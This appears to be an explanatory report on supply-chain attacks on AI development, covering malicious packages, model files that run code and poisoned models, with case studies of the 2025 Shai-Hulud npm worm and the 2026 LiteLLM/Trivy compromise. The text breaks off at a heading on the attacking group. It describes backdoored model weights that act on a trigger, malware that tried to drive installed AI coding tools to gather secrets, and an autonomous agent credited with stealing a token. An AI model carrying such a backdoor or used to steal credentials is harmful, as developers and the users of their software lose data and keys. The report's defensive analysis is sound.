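# Supply-chain attacks on AI development: malicious packages, booby-trapped model files and poisoned models

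## What AI developers take from others, and how an attack travels through it

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts a component that victims choose to install, or the site or tool that delivers it, and everyone who uses the component receives the change. In 2020 Russian hackers put malicious code into updates of Orion, a network-management program from SolarWinds, and about 18,000 organisations received it. In March 2024 the developer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library present in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name "Jia Tan" had planted it after working for more than two years to gain control of the project.

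AI development has the same exposure and some of its own. An ordinary program's supply chain is mostly other people's source code, but an AI project also takes in models, datasets and specialised development platforms, as *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) points out. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued with agencies from seven other countries, divides the supply chain into five layers: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) gives run-time environments their own layer, but its list of components is much the same, and even a small project uses all of them.

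### One project, from rented machine to published model

A developer who wants a model that sorts customer complaints by topic might start by renting a computer with a GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic in training. She then installs some packages, downloads a model and a dataset, fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on that dataset, and publishes the result.

Before she types anything, the rented machine is running the cloud provider's software, an operating-system image that somebody else assembled, and the GPU's drivers and firmware, none of which she will inspect. NCSC New Zealand considers most of these risks common to all computer systems, but notes that AI accelerators add their own drivers and firmware, and that a provider can pass on problems from its suppliers or from other customers who share its resources.

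Next she runs an install command. The installer fetches the packages she named from a package registry, a public service that hosts code written by others, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Almost anyone can upload to a registry, and PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects that year. Each package also lists its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run, and the installer fetches those too, along with their own dependencies.

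The number of strangers this adds depends on how one counts. Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, cite a median of 8 to 10 further packages for each dependency a developer declares. *PyPitfall* (2025), which covered 378,573 PyPI packages, found an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 indirect dependencies. The second figure is a mean that counts a package each time it appears in the dependency tree, so it overstates the number of distinct authors. The number of accounts is arguably a better measure, since an attacker who steals one password can publish to every package that account has access to. Ding and Stevens used only Python's standard library to write 44 modules, most of them replacements for popular Python libraries. The replacements made 88 indirect packages unnecessary, and those packages were maintained by 128 PyPI accounts.

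Installing a package can run its code. On npm, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), the installer automatically runs a package's install scripts with the user's full privileges, before the developer calls any of its functions. Only 2.2% of npm packages declare such scripts, but one malicious script is enough for an attack, and code that doesn't run at installation can still run when a program imports the package.

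The model comes from a model hub, most likely Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. The download is a repository containing the weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves), a configuration, a tokenizer (the part that cuts text into the pieces a model reads) and sometimes Python code. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several places to tamper: code in the repository can execute at load time, an altered tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split, and an adapter, a small file of additional weights, can change a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. A weights file in Python's pickle format can also run code when someone opens it.

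Whoever uploaded the model probably didn't train it from scratch either. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) traced 109,211 models on Hugging Face and found that 98,436 (90.1%) descend from 161 base models. One family spanned 40 generations of fine-tuning. The researchers started from models that applications use and followed family links outward, which favours big families, so the share across all of Hugging Face is probably lower.

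Datasets are harder to trace. Of the 3,859 applications that Ma and colleagues collected, only 308 named their datasets directly, and the researchers could link only 68 of the 2,406 datasets they identified to another dataset. A developer who uses a dataset is mainly trusting content rather than code, and whoever wrote or edited the examples influences what the model learns.

The developer then trains her model with all of this loaded on one machine and uploads the result, which makes her a supplier too. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced one sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads to 449 code repositories, 24 fine-tuned descendants and 82 applications on Hugging Face. A public security database had flagged the classifier because loading its pickle file could run arbitrary code. The researchers also examined recurring patterns in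 how developers' code used flagged models, and found no step that verified where a model came from.

### Tokens and build pipelines

By the end of this project, the developer's machine holds a key to the cloud account, a token with permission to upload to the hub, probably another for the site that stores her code, and perhaps keys to one or two commercial models. A token is a secret string that lets a program act for a person or project. Programs have to use tokens when nobody is there to type them in, so tokens tend to be stored in files and environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts). An installed package can usually read both. The software around a model adds more secrets. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes experiment trackers that store credentials, gateways that put many model providers behind one address, and configuration files that reveal an organisation's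 API keys if a server accidentally exposes the files.

*CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, by which time it had 37,100 downloads.

A token that can publish a popular package is worth more than any of these. It is often stored in a build pipeline (also called CI/CD), the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes software. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* describes attackers who altered projects' pipelines on GitHub, the code-hosting site, to send stored PyPI tokens to outside servers. The attackers got some tokens but do not appear to have used them on PyPI, which cancelled all the affected ones.

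Other attackers did use what they stole. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers published 41 malicious releases of 15 existing packages. The attacker had only a publishing token in six of the incidents and the maintainer's registry account in the other six. In the most recent incident, on 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a very widely used JavaScript package for web requests.

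Registries' main defense against stolen tokens is trusted publishing. The maintainer registers a specific pipeline with the registry, and at each release that pipeline proves its identity and receives a short-lived token, so there is no long-lived secret to steal. By PyPI's count, more than 50,000 projects used it in 2025 and it accounted for over 20% of uploaded files, so most uploads still didn't use it. Trusted publishing also doesn't stop an attacker who breaks into the pipeline, because the malicious release then has the same proof of origin as a legitimate one. In December 2024, for example, attackers exploited a weakness in the pipeline of Ultralytics, the package behind the YOLO image-recognition models, and got cryptocurrency-mining code into the official release.

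### How far one bad release spreads

Some invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. Package P reads configuration files. Three other packages depend on P, and twelve more depend on one of those three, so installing any of 16 packages (P included) puts P on the machine. Suppose each of the 16 gets 100 fresh installs an hour, all on different machines, and half of those machines insist on an older version of P that they have recorded. An attacker's release of P stays up for three hours. The number of machines that install it is

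16 packages × 100 installs × 3 hours × ½ = 2,400.

Only 150 of those machines belong to people who asked for P by name. If one machine in a hundred also holds a token for publishing some other package, the attacker gets 24 tokens and can use each one to repeat the attack through another package. The Shai-Hulud worm automated this step on npm in 2025.

Real dependency networks are far more lopsided than this. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) mapped 13,486 packages for work with language models. Most of the separate dependency trees (72.38%) contain fewer than five packages, so an attack on a package picked at random would usually spread to few others, if any. But the five most connected packages average 1,207 dependents each, and a fault in transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, would directly or indirectly affect more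 than 1,300 packages, about a tenth of the total. These are counts of packages, not machines, but they show why an attacker would spend months targeting the maintainer of a widely used package.

The other factor is time. PyPI handled 66% of its malware reports in 2025 within four hours and 92% within a day, though those times count only from when someone noticed the malware. Most of the hijacked releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed were noticed quickly, so an installer set to reject releases less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41. By contrast, the malware that stole Amazon credentials went unnoticed for more than three years.

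### Malicious package, malicious model file, poisoned model

News reports tend to use "malicious model" for very different attacks, and a defence against one can be useless against another.

| | Malicious package | Malicious model file | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the harm sits | Code in a package release | Code in a file or repository offered as a model | The weights |
| When it acts | On installation or import | When the user loads or runs the model | When the model runs, usually only on a chosen input, the trigger |
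| What it hits first | The machine and its secrets | The machine and its secrets | The model's output, and whatever relies on it |
| Does a format that stores only weights help? | No | Yes, if the user also refuses code from the repository | No |

The difference between them is clear if the developer works on a machine with no network connection and no secrets. A malicious package or model file could still wreck her work there, but it would find no secrets to steal and could not send anything out. A poisoned model would be unaffected. She would test it, find that it sorts complaints correctly, and put it into service with the hidden behaviour intact.

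NCSC New Zealand makes the same distinction between code added to a model's package and changes to the model itself, and describes a case that resembles both. Attackers can hide pieces of ordinary malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. This case belongs with malicious model files because the weights only hide the malware, and some program still has to reassemble the pieces and run them. Backdoors in a model's architecture are harder to classify. They are in the sequence of computations rather than in the learned numbers, so a scanner can sometimes find them in the file, but like a poisoned model, they manipulate the output on a chosen input.

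### Attacks and accidental flaws

Many of the problems that travel down the same chain are mistakes rather than attacks. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* counts both as security issues, because its definition covers "any adversarial or accidental conditions" that undermine an AI system. A bug in a shared library reaches the people downstream the same way a backdoor would, with the next install.

Flaws are also much more common. Ma and colleagues found that 49% of the applications they studied depend on libraries with known vulnerabilities, and that about 70% of those applications could reduce the risk by updating. The 49% probably overstates the danger, because a flaw does no harm until an attacker finds a way to exploit it, and that usually requires the application to run the faulty code. Ding and Stevens cite research in which more than 70% of the code in an average Python project's dependencies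 never ran. Not using a package's code offers much less protection when the package is malicious, because its author can put the harmful part in a script that runs during installation.

The flagged classifier with 655,000 downloads shows how easily an unsafe file can be mistaken for an attack. A scanner flags a file for what it could do when loaded, which is not evidence of what the publisher intended. Reporting the number of flagged models as the number of attacks therefore overstates the attacks, because many flagged models only reflect unsafe habits.

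The advice for a known flaw is to install the newest version quickly, but when a package has been hijacked, the newest version is the dangerous one and waiting a day helps. Santos-Grueiro measured such a conflict in pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages. An optional pnpm rule refuses any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one had. The rule blocked 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, 14 of them because of a single release, semver 6.3.1, a security fix that its maintainers had published by hand.

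## The Shai-Hulud worm in the npm registry, 2025

Shai-Hulud was a worm, malware that spreads from one victim to the next without anyone directing it. It spread through npm in September and November 2025 by stealing developers' publishing tokens and using them to release infected versions of their packages. The name comes from the giant sandworms in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the worm got this name because it published stolen secrets in public GitHub repositories with "Shai-Hulud" in their names.

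### The Nx compromise, August 2025

The worm probably started with tokens stolen about three weeks earlier from users of Nx, a tool for building and testing large software projects. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's report on the incident, traces the break-in to an automated check on the titles of pull requests, which are changes that outsiders propose to a project on GitHub. The check pasted each title into a command, so any commands an attacker wrote into a title would run with the project's own permissions. The attackers used this to start Nx's publishing pipeline with an altered script, which sent them the project's npm token.

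On 26 August the attackers published malicious versions of Nx, which had about 6 million installs a week, and the versions stayed up for four hours. An install script searched each machine for secrets, tried to use AI tools installed there (such as Claude and Gemini), and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories. The Nx team could tell that the malicious releases hadn't come through its pipeline because they had no provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build pipeline produced a file. But npm also installs packages that have no attestation, so its absence didn't protect anyone who installed them.

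GitHub took the repositories offline the next morning. By then the secrets had been public for about eight hours, long enough for other people to copy them, as the cloud-security company Wiz points out in *s1ngularity*. An attacker then used leaked GitHub tokens to make more than 5,500 private repositories public, affecting over 400 users and organisations.

The Nx malware stole tokens but did not publish packages with them. Wiz (2025) estimates that the September worm began with GitHub tokens stolen in this attack. The security researcher ramimac (2025), in *Shai-Hulud*, writes that the attacker also used npm tokens leaked through Nx, and suspects that the attacker used some of the GitHub tokens to obtain more npm tokens.

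### How the worm copied itself

Trigger.dev, a software company hit in November, and Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describe essentially the same cycle:

1. A developer or a build pipeline installs an infected package, and npm automatically runs the install script that the worm added to it.
2. The script searches the machine for npm tokens, GitHub tokens and keys to cloud accounts. For part of this it runs TruffleHog, a legitimate program that security teams use to find exposed secrets.
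3. With the victim's GitHub token, the script creates a public repository and uploads what it found.
4. If it found an npm token that works, it looks up the other packages that the token's owner maintains, adds itself to each one, raises the version number and publishes them.

The process then repeats from step 1 for everyone whose installer accepts the new version. The attacker has to steal the first token and publish the first infected package, but after that each victim supplies the token and packages for the next round.

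Suppose that each infected package reaches 200 new machines before npm removes it, that one machine in 100 holds a usable npm token, and that each token can publish five packages the worm has not yet infected. One infected package then leads to

200 machines × 1/100 × 5 packages = 10 more infected packages.

Those 10 lead to 100, and the 100 to 1,000, for a total of 1,111 infected packages after three rounds. The outbreak dies out only if the product falls below 1. Removing packages faster would end the outbreak if it cut the 200 machines to fewer than 20. A registry could instead require a second proof of identity before publishing. If that made 19 of every 20 stolen tokens useless, each infected package would lead to an average of half a new one, and an outbreak would end after two packages on average.

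Few of the packages that the worm infected had many others depending on them, the same lopsided pattern that Hu and colleagues found when they mapped dependency networks. Wiz found that of the nearly 800 packages infected in November, only about 230 had any dependents and only 18 had 100 or more. The worm grew because it occasionally got a token for a popular package.

### The September wave

The first infected package was probably rxnt-authentication, published on 14 September 2025. Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack* attributes this finding to the security company ReversingLabs. The worm soon reached much better-known packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. GitHub, which runs npm, removed the infected releases and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the malware.

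Published counts differ by a factor of almost four, mainly because some sources count packages and others count versions. SecurityWeek's *Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attack* reports more than 180 packages and more than 700 malicious versions, published through over 40 developer accounts. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and over 500 versions. The most quoted figure, over 500 packages, comes from *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. GitHub also said it had removed more than 500 packages. Given the other counts, both figures probably refer to versions. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* reports over 700 packages, which looks like SecurityWeek's count of versions mislabeled as packages.

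The confirmed thefts were far fewer than any of these counts might suggest. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* initially found 36 GitHub users with secrets exposed in the worm's repositories, and eight whose private repositories it had made public. The attacker had also set up a second collection point on a free web service, which accepted only 100 requests and then shut the address off. (The secrets sent there remained readable in logs on GitHub, so the mistake didn't make them safe.)

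### The November wave

The second wave began early on 24 November. One way the attackers got in was through PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use a product. One of PostHog's automated GitHub checks ran an outsider's code with the project's own permissions, the same weakness that had let attackers into Nx three months before.

The attacker had changed the malware so that its script ran before the rest of the installation. On developers' own machines, it worked in the background so that the install didn't seem slow. If it found no GitHub token, it now searched GitHub for a repository created by an earlier victim's infection, took that victim's token from it, and uploaded the new secrets to the earlier victim's account. A company's secrets could therefore be public in a stranger's account even if the company found nothing in its own. Trigger.dev reports that if the malware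 found nothing to steal or use to spread, it tried to delete the user's entire home directory.

Counts of infected packages rose during the day. Trigger.dev's report gives over 500, while Wiz reported about 700 and then nearly 800. Some totals are again higher because they count each infected version separately. The worm published three infected versions of each of 17 packages belonging to the API-tool company Postman, so an analyst could correctly record either 17 packages or 51 releases.

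The number of repositories of stolen data is a poor guide to the number of victims, because a build pipeline that ran ten times could upload the same secrets ten times. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) collected more than 30,000 repositories, but Wiz later counted just over 12,000 distinct machines. Only 23% of infections were on developers' own machines, and most of the rest were in build pipelines. Two packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing message-based software, accounted for over 60% of all infections.

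Wiz found up to 400,000 different strings that looked like secrets. TruffleHog can check whether a secret works, but the attacker had not set it to keep only those that did. About 2.5% of the strings, or roughly 10,000, passed such a check, and more than half of those were login tokens that expire quickly. A separate count by GitGuardian, a company that specialises in leaked secrets, implies about 3,700 valid ones, so a few thousand is a reasonable estimate of the secrets worth stealing. The malware was also supposed to copy everything in the victims' cloud password stores, but a bug left the file for this data empty every time. The likely cause is that a failure at any one of three cloud providers cancelled the whole step. Some cloud keys still leaked through other files.

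About a week after the outbreak, over 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked. By 28 December, more than 90% had stopped working and about a dozen were still valid, according to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*. But only about half of the leaked cloud keys had been revoked, and hundreds still worked.

New infections continued for a month at 100 to 200 repositories a day. Over 90% of them came from one add-on for code editors, which the attacker had infected using a publishing key stolen from AsyncAPI. The add-on registry had withdrawn the malicious version 1.0.1 and gone back to 1.0.0, but editors only update to a higher version number, so those with 1.0.1 installed kept the malware. The infections nearly stopped once AsyncAPI published a clean version 1.1.0 on 24 December. About 5% came from companies' private copies of npm packages, which still supplied releases that npm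 had deleted.

### What victims reported

The infection of Postman's packages was close to a controlled test of one safeguard, requiring a human login with a second factor to publish a package. Postman's report, Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*, describes an automated build that had no lockfile (the file that records which exact version of each dependency to install) and therefore fetched the newest AsyncAPI packages, which the worm had just infected. The build had access to an npm token that could publish many Postman packages. The worm did not infect the packages that required the human login, but all 17 that lacked this setting had infected releases within fifteen minutes. Postman says the exposure lasted about six hours, although its timeline shows npm removing the last infected versions nearly eleven hours after the build began.

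Zapier, which connects online services, also got the worm from AsyncAPI, through an indirect dependency that an automatic update had brought in. Infected versions of its packages were available for 4 hours and 40 minutes. The company found no loss of customer data.

An engineer at Trigger.dev installed packages for an experiment on the evening of 24 November. The attacker then had access to the engineer's GitHub account for 17 hours. In that time someone made 669 copies of the company's repositories, then overwrote 199 branches (parallel versions of the code) in ten minutes. The company restored all the branches within seven hours. The attack did not affect its npm packages because the engineer's laptop had no npm token on it, and a token alone would not have been enough to publish.

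The largest loss that a named victim has linked to the worm came a month later. Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, says the November wave exposed its source code and its key for publishing in Google's Chrome Web Store. On 24 December an attacker used the key to release a tampered version of the company's browser extension, which emptied 2,520 wallets of about $8.5 million. The company has "high confidence" that the two events are "likely related", and Wiz independently found the company's Chrome Web Store credentials among the leaked secrets.

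### AI tools and AI keys

The worm infected any package it could publish with stolen tokens, whether or not the package was related to AI. Wiz's list of infected packages for November includes Stagehand, which lets AI models operate a web browser; mcp-use, which connects models to outside tools; and packages from the chatbot company Voiceflow for working with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also includes Voiceflow's code-formatting rules and several tools for checking South African identity numbers, which suggests that the attacker wasn't choosing targets.

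AI developers were nevertheless exposed like everyone else, and they also had keys for AI services to lose. More than 200 of these stolen keys, including ones for OpenAI and Google's Gemini, still worked on 28 December, when most of the stolen npm and GitHub tokens did not. Anyone who holds such a key can run models at the owner's expense. The AI keys lasted longer because GitHub could revoke its own tokens and npm's centrally, whereas the owners of AI keys often had to notice the leak and act themselves.

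Neither Wiz nor the victims who published reports describe any change to a model's weights or training data. The case is good evidence that someone could reach both at an AI company with stolen cloud keys and GitHub tokens, though it provides no evidence that anyone did. The worm spread through JavaScript packages, while most training software is written in Python, so AI companies' websites, chat interfaces and agent tools were more exposed than their training runs.

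The evidence that AI helped to write the worm is weaker. Unit 42 has "moderate confidence" that the September attacker used a language model, based on comments and emojis in the script. But many people also put emojis in scripts they write themselves, and a developer able to write the rest of this worm would not have needed much help.

### What npm and GitHub changed

Before the worm, many maintainers published with "classic" npm tokens, which gave broad access to an account. The newer granular tokens cover only chosen packages and permissions, but they too could last indefinitely. In September 2025, GitHub announced in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it would allow only three ways of publishing: from the maintainer's own machine with a second login factor, with a granular token that lasts seven days, or through trusted publishing.

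The rules that followed were looser than this plan. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), dated 29 September, set a default lifetime of seven days and a maximum of 90 for new granular tokens that can publish. heise online's *After major attack* reports that these limits took effect on 13 October. GitHub also stopped new users from choosing six-digit codes from an app as their second factor, and directed them to passkeys or security keys. An attacker can collect a six-digit code through a fake login page and use it at once, but a passkey works only on the site it belongs to. The week before the worm appeared, a phishing message posing as npm support had led to the hijacking of 18 very popular packages.

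GitHub stopped allowing new classic tokens on 5 November and announced that existing ones would stop working on 19 November (*npm security update*, 2025). It did not revoke them until 9 December (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). On the same day it introduced logins that expire after two hours, and that week it began making a second factor the default for new packages, while existing packages kept their old settings.

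The November wave began five days after the original deadline of 19 November, but before the actual one. Aikido, a security company that tracked both waves, thinks the attacker wanted to strike once more before the tokens stopped working. Keeping to the original deadline would have disabled every classic token before the outbreak, though it's unclear how many of the tokens the worm used were classic.

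Maintainers objected to some of the changes, partly because of the extra work. GitHub withdrew the command for creating classic tokens from a terminal on 5 November but didn't provide one for granular tokens until 9 December, and developers asked when it would arrive. Another change stopped older versions of Yarn, an alternative installer, from working properly with npm's login, so GitHub temporarily restored the old method. It also conceded that replacing tokens so often "can be challenging for automation workflows". One developer objected that a session token is still a single point of failure, because anyone who steals it within the two hours has the same access as the maintainer. GitHub's answer is that publishing during a session still requires the second factor.

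A more serious gap is that GitHub still lets users create tokens for build pipelines that skip the second factor. The worm infected Postman's packages within fifteen minutes, so it could use such a token equally well with seven days left or 90. Shorter lifetimes do help against attackers who save stolen tokens to start a new campaign weeks or months later, a tactic identified in GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025). A seven-day token stolen through Nx in August would have expired before the worm appeared in mid-September. But no change to npm's own tokens could have protected Trust Wallet's key to the Chrome Web Store.

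Later changes aim to limit the worm's spread. GitHub (2026) describes staged publishing, available since May 2026, which holds a new release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Staged publishing would stop the worm from spreading through a stolen pipeline token, but maintainers have to switch it on. Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updater, has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes.

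npm version 12, which GitHub announced in June 2026, turns off install scripts unless the user approves them. Wiz traced 99% of the November infections to an install script, and this change is the one most likely to slow a similar worm. Malicious code that runs on import would still work, but only once someone used the package.

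## The LiteLLM compromise, March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to language models. They got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build pipeline.

### Why LiteLLM was worth attacking

Each company that sells access to language models has its own request format and issues its own keys. LiteLLM lets a developer write a request once and send it to any of more than 100 providers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026). It can also track costs and switch to another provider when one fails. Many organisations run it as a gateway for all their programs' requests to models. The gateway needs a key for every provider it uses, which is why the security company Integrity360 calls it a "credential aggregator by design".

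Many people also have LiteLLM without having chosen it, because other packages install it as a dependency. These include CrewAI and DSPy, which developers use to build applications on language models, and MLflow, which records machine-learning experiments.

### Trivy, 19 March

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities. Trend Micro reports that thousands of projects run it in their build pipelines. A scanner has to read a project's files, and it often runs on a machine that also holds the project's publishing tokens. Anyone who controls the scanner can therefore run code on that machine, and reading the files there is unlikely to look suspicious because scanners normally do so.

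The break-in began in late February, when attackers exploited a misconfigured automation on GitHub to steal a privileged token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the attackers kept some access. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security company SOCRadar, attributes the February theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and only the March attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group. Aqua's timeline doesn't separate the two.

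At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. Pipelines that used those labels then ran the attackers' script, even if they had used the same version for years. The script stole secrets before running the real scan, so users saw the usual results. Pipelines that identified the add-on by its commit hash (an identifier computed from the code itself) were safe, because the attackers couldn't change which code a hash refers to.

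The attackers also released a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4, which was available for a little over three hours. Some of the redirected labels stayed in place for about twelve hours. Aqua found no sign that its commercial products were affected. It builds them on separate systems and adopts open-source Trivy releases only after a delay and a security review. But the attackers still had access to the open-source project on 22 March, when they published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

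### How the attackers got LiteLLM's token

LiteLLM's pipeline installed the Trivy scanner without specifying a version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, identifies two further mistakes. Every step of the pipeline, from testing to publishing, ran in one shared environment, and the long-lived PyPI credentials were stored there as environment variables. Trivy could therefore read a publishing token it did not need.

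Sources differ on how the malicious packages then reached PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the attacker's suspected takeover of a maintainer's PyPI account and signs that the uploads bypassed the pipeline. SOCRadar mentions another version, in which the infected pipeline published the packages itself. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the uploads to a token exposed through Trivy.

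LiteLLM's and PyPI's explanations are compatible. Uploads with a PyPI token are made under the account that created it, so an upload with a stolen token can easily look like a hijacked account. Most likely, the malicious Trivy took the token from the pipeline and the attackers then used it to upload packages from elsewhere. The explanation that the pipeline itself published the packages fits LiteLLM's evidence worst.

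Besides this token, the attackers had a compromised GitHub account. Proulx (2026), a researcher at Boost Security, found that they used it to close the public warning about the malware, deface 15 of the organisation's repositories and make 70 private ones public. The malware was only in the files on PyPI, not in the main branch of LiteLLM's source, so anyone who read the public code before installing the package would not have found it.

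*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, treats this mismatch between source and package as the main warning of the case. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the attack, so anyone who checks for proof of origin could now spot a release uploaded with a stolen token, as they could with the malicious Nx versions.

### What the malware did

The first malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC. Its harmful code was in the file that runs the gateway, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a startup file of a type that Python reads every time it starts. These files normally list where to find packages, but they can also contain code. Starting any Python program in the same environment would now run the malware, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. Blocking install scripts, the protection that npm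 later adopted, would not have prevented the malware from running.

The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and environment variables, including those that usually hold OpenAI and Anthropic keys. It encrypted the data and sent it to a web address chosen to look like LiteLLM's. According to SOCRadar, the malware also installed a backdoor and tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines.

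The malware was discovered because it had a bug. Its startup file launched another copy of Python to do the stealing, and that copy read the startup file and launched another, until the machine ran out of memory. Engineers who investigated the crashes traced them to LiteLLM. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed up much longer. The developer Callum McMahon was one of the people who reported it to PyPI. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how he used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious and to find PyPI's security contact.

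### Downloads and victims

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, a figure that many news reports repeat. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from the first upload to the quarantine that blocked further downloads. PyPI is the best source because it runs the registry, and by its account the first report of malware arrived only after 1 hour and 19 minutes, so the 40-minute figure is almost certainly wrong.

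Snyk also estimates that LiteLLM gets roughly 3.4 million downloads a day. If every download during those 152 minutes had fetched a malicious version, the total would have been

3,400,000 × 152 / 1,440 ≈ 359,000.

PyPI counted just over 119,000 installs of the compromised versions. It estimates normal traffic at about 1,700 installs a minute, or 258,000 over the whole period, so a little under half of the installs fetched the newest version. Most of the rest were probably protected because they specified an older version. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs) was safe for this reason. An installer set to ignore releases less than three days old, which PyPI now recommends, would also have blocked both compromised versions.

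The number of affected organisations was probably far below even 119,000, because automated builds so often download the same package repeatedly. One busy build pipeline can account for many downloads, as it could for many of Shai-Hulud's repositories of stolen data. Some downloads also come from security companies that never run the code, or go to machines with no secrets on them. A company's private copy of PyPI has the opposite effect, since it may download a package once and pass it to hundreds of machines, but repeated downloads probably outweigh this.

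### Mercor and its customers

The best-known victim is Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion that recruits experts to produce training data for AI models. In a statement quoted by The Record, Mercor said it was one of thousands of firms affected by the LiteLLM compromise, though it had no obvious way to count the others. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) lists Mercor as the first organisation to acknowledge being a victim of the campaign.

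Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to Fortune (2026), unconfirmed reports say the breach exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. It released a sample that included data from Slack and a ticketing system. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* says it is unclear how Lapsus$ got this data, although Integrity360 reports that the group was working with TeamPCP.

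OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports that Meta halted its work with Mercor over the breach. That entry is an AI-generated summary of news reports, so it is weak evidence on its own. The breach is well established, but the loss of the laboratories' data is plausible but unproven. None of these claims involves altered training data. Still, a training-data supplier knows a good deal about what its customers want their models to learn, and a breach of the supplier can expose that information even if the laboratory never installed LiteLLM.

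### The 2,500 organisations

In August 2026, the security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock published analyses of data stolen in the campaign. Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files and traced 118,829 sets of data from build pipelines to 2,488 corporate domains. It attributed all of this to the LiteLLM compromise. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports 434,000 exposed pipelines, but that figure appears to be the number of files, not pipelines.

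SOCRadar checked the dates in a version of the dataset that covers 2,188 organisations. For 2,085 of them (95%), the theft began before malicious LiteLLM became available on 24 March. The earliest record is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers redirected Trivy's labels. So most of these organisations were first exposed through Trivy, and LiteLLM was probably another victim of the same theft.

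That leaves 103 organisations whose data first appears on 24 March. The number that lost secrets through LiteLLM could be higher, since some of the other 2,085 may have been hit twice. GitGuardian (2026) also notes that many of the stolen files contain nothing that identifies their owner. Still, the headline claim that the LiteLLM attack exposed 2,500 organisations is wrong, or at least attributes to LiteLLM exposures that were mostly due to Trivy.

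An organisation's appearance in the data doesn't prove that it was broken into either. CloudSEK's "high" confidence rating means that a file very probably came from the organisation's systems (The Hacker News, 2026). It doesn't show that anyone used the credentials in the file. Volkswagen has a high rating and 2,242 pipeline runs in SOCRadar's list, but no exposed secrets. Across the whole dataset, 157 organisations exposed OpenAI keys and 321 exposed keys to Amazon's cloud.

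Attackers used some of what they stole. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, found that the Trivy compromise led to the theft of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. It also reports that the security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP.

### TeamPCP

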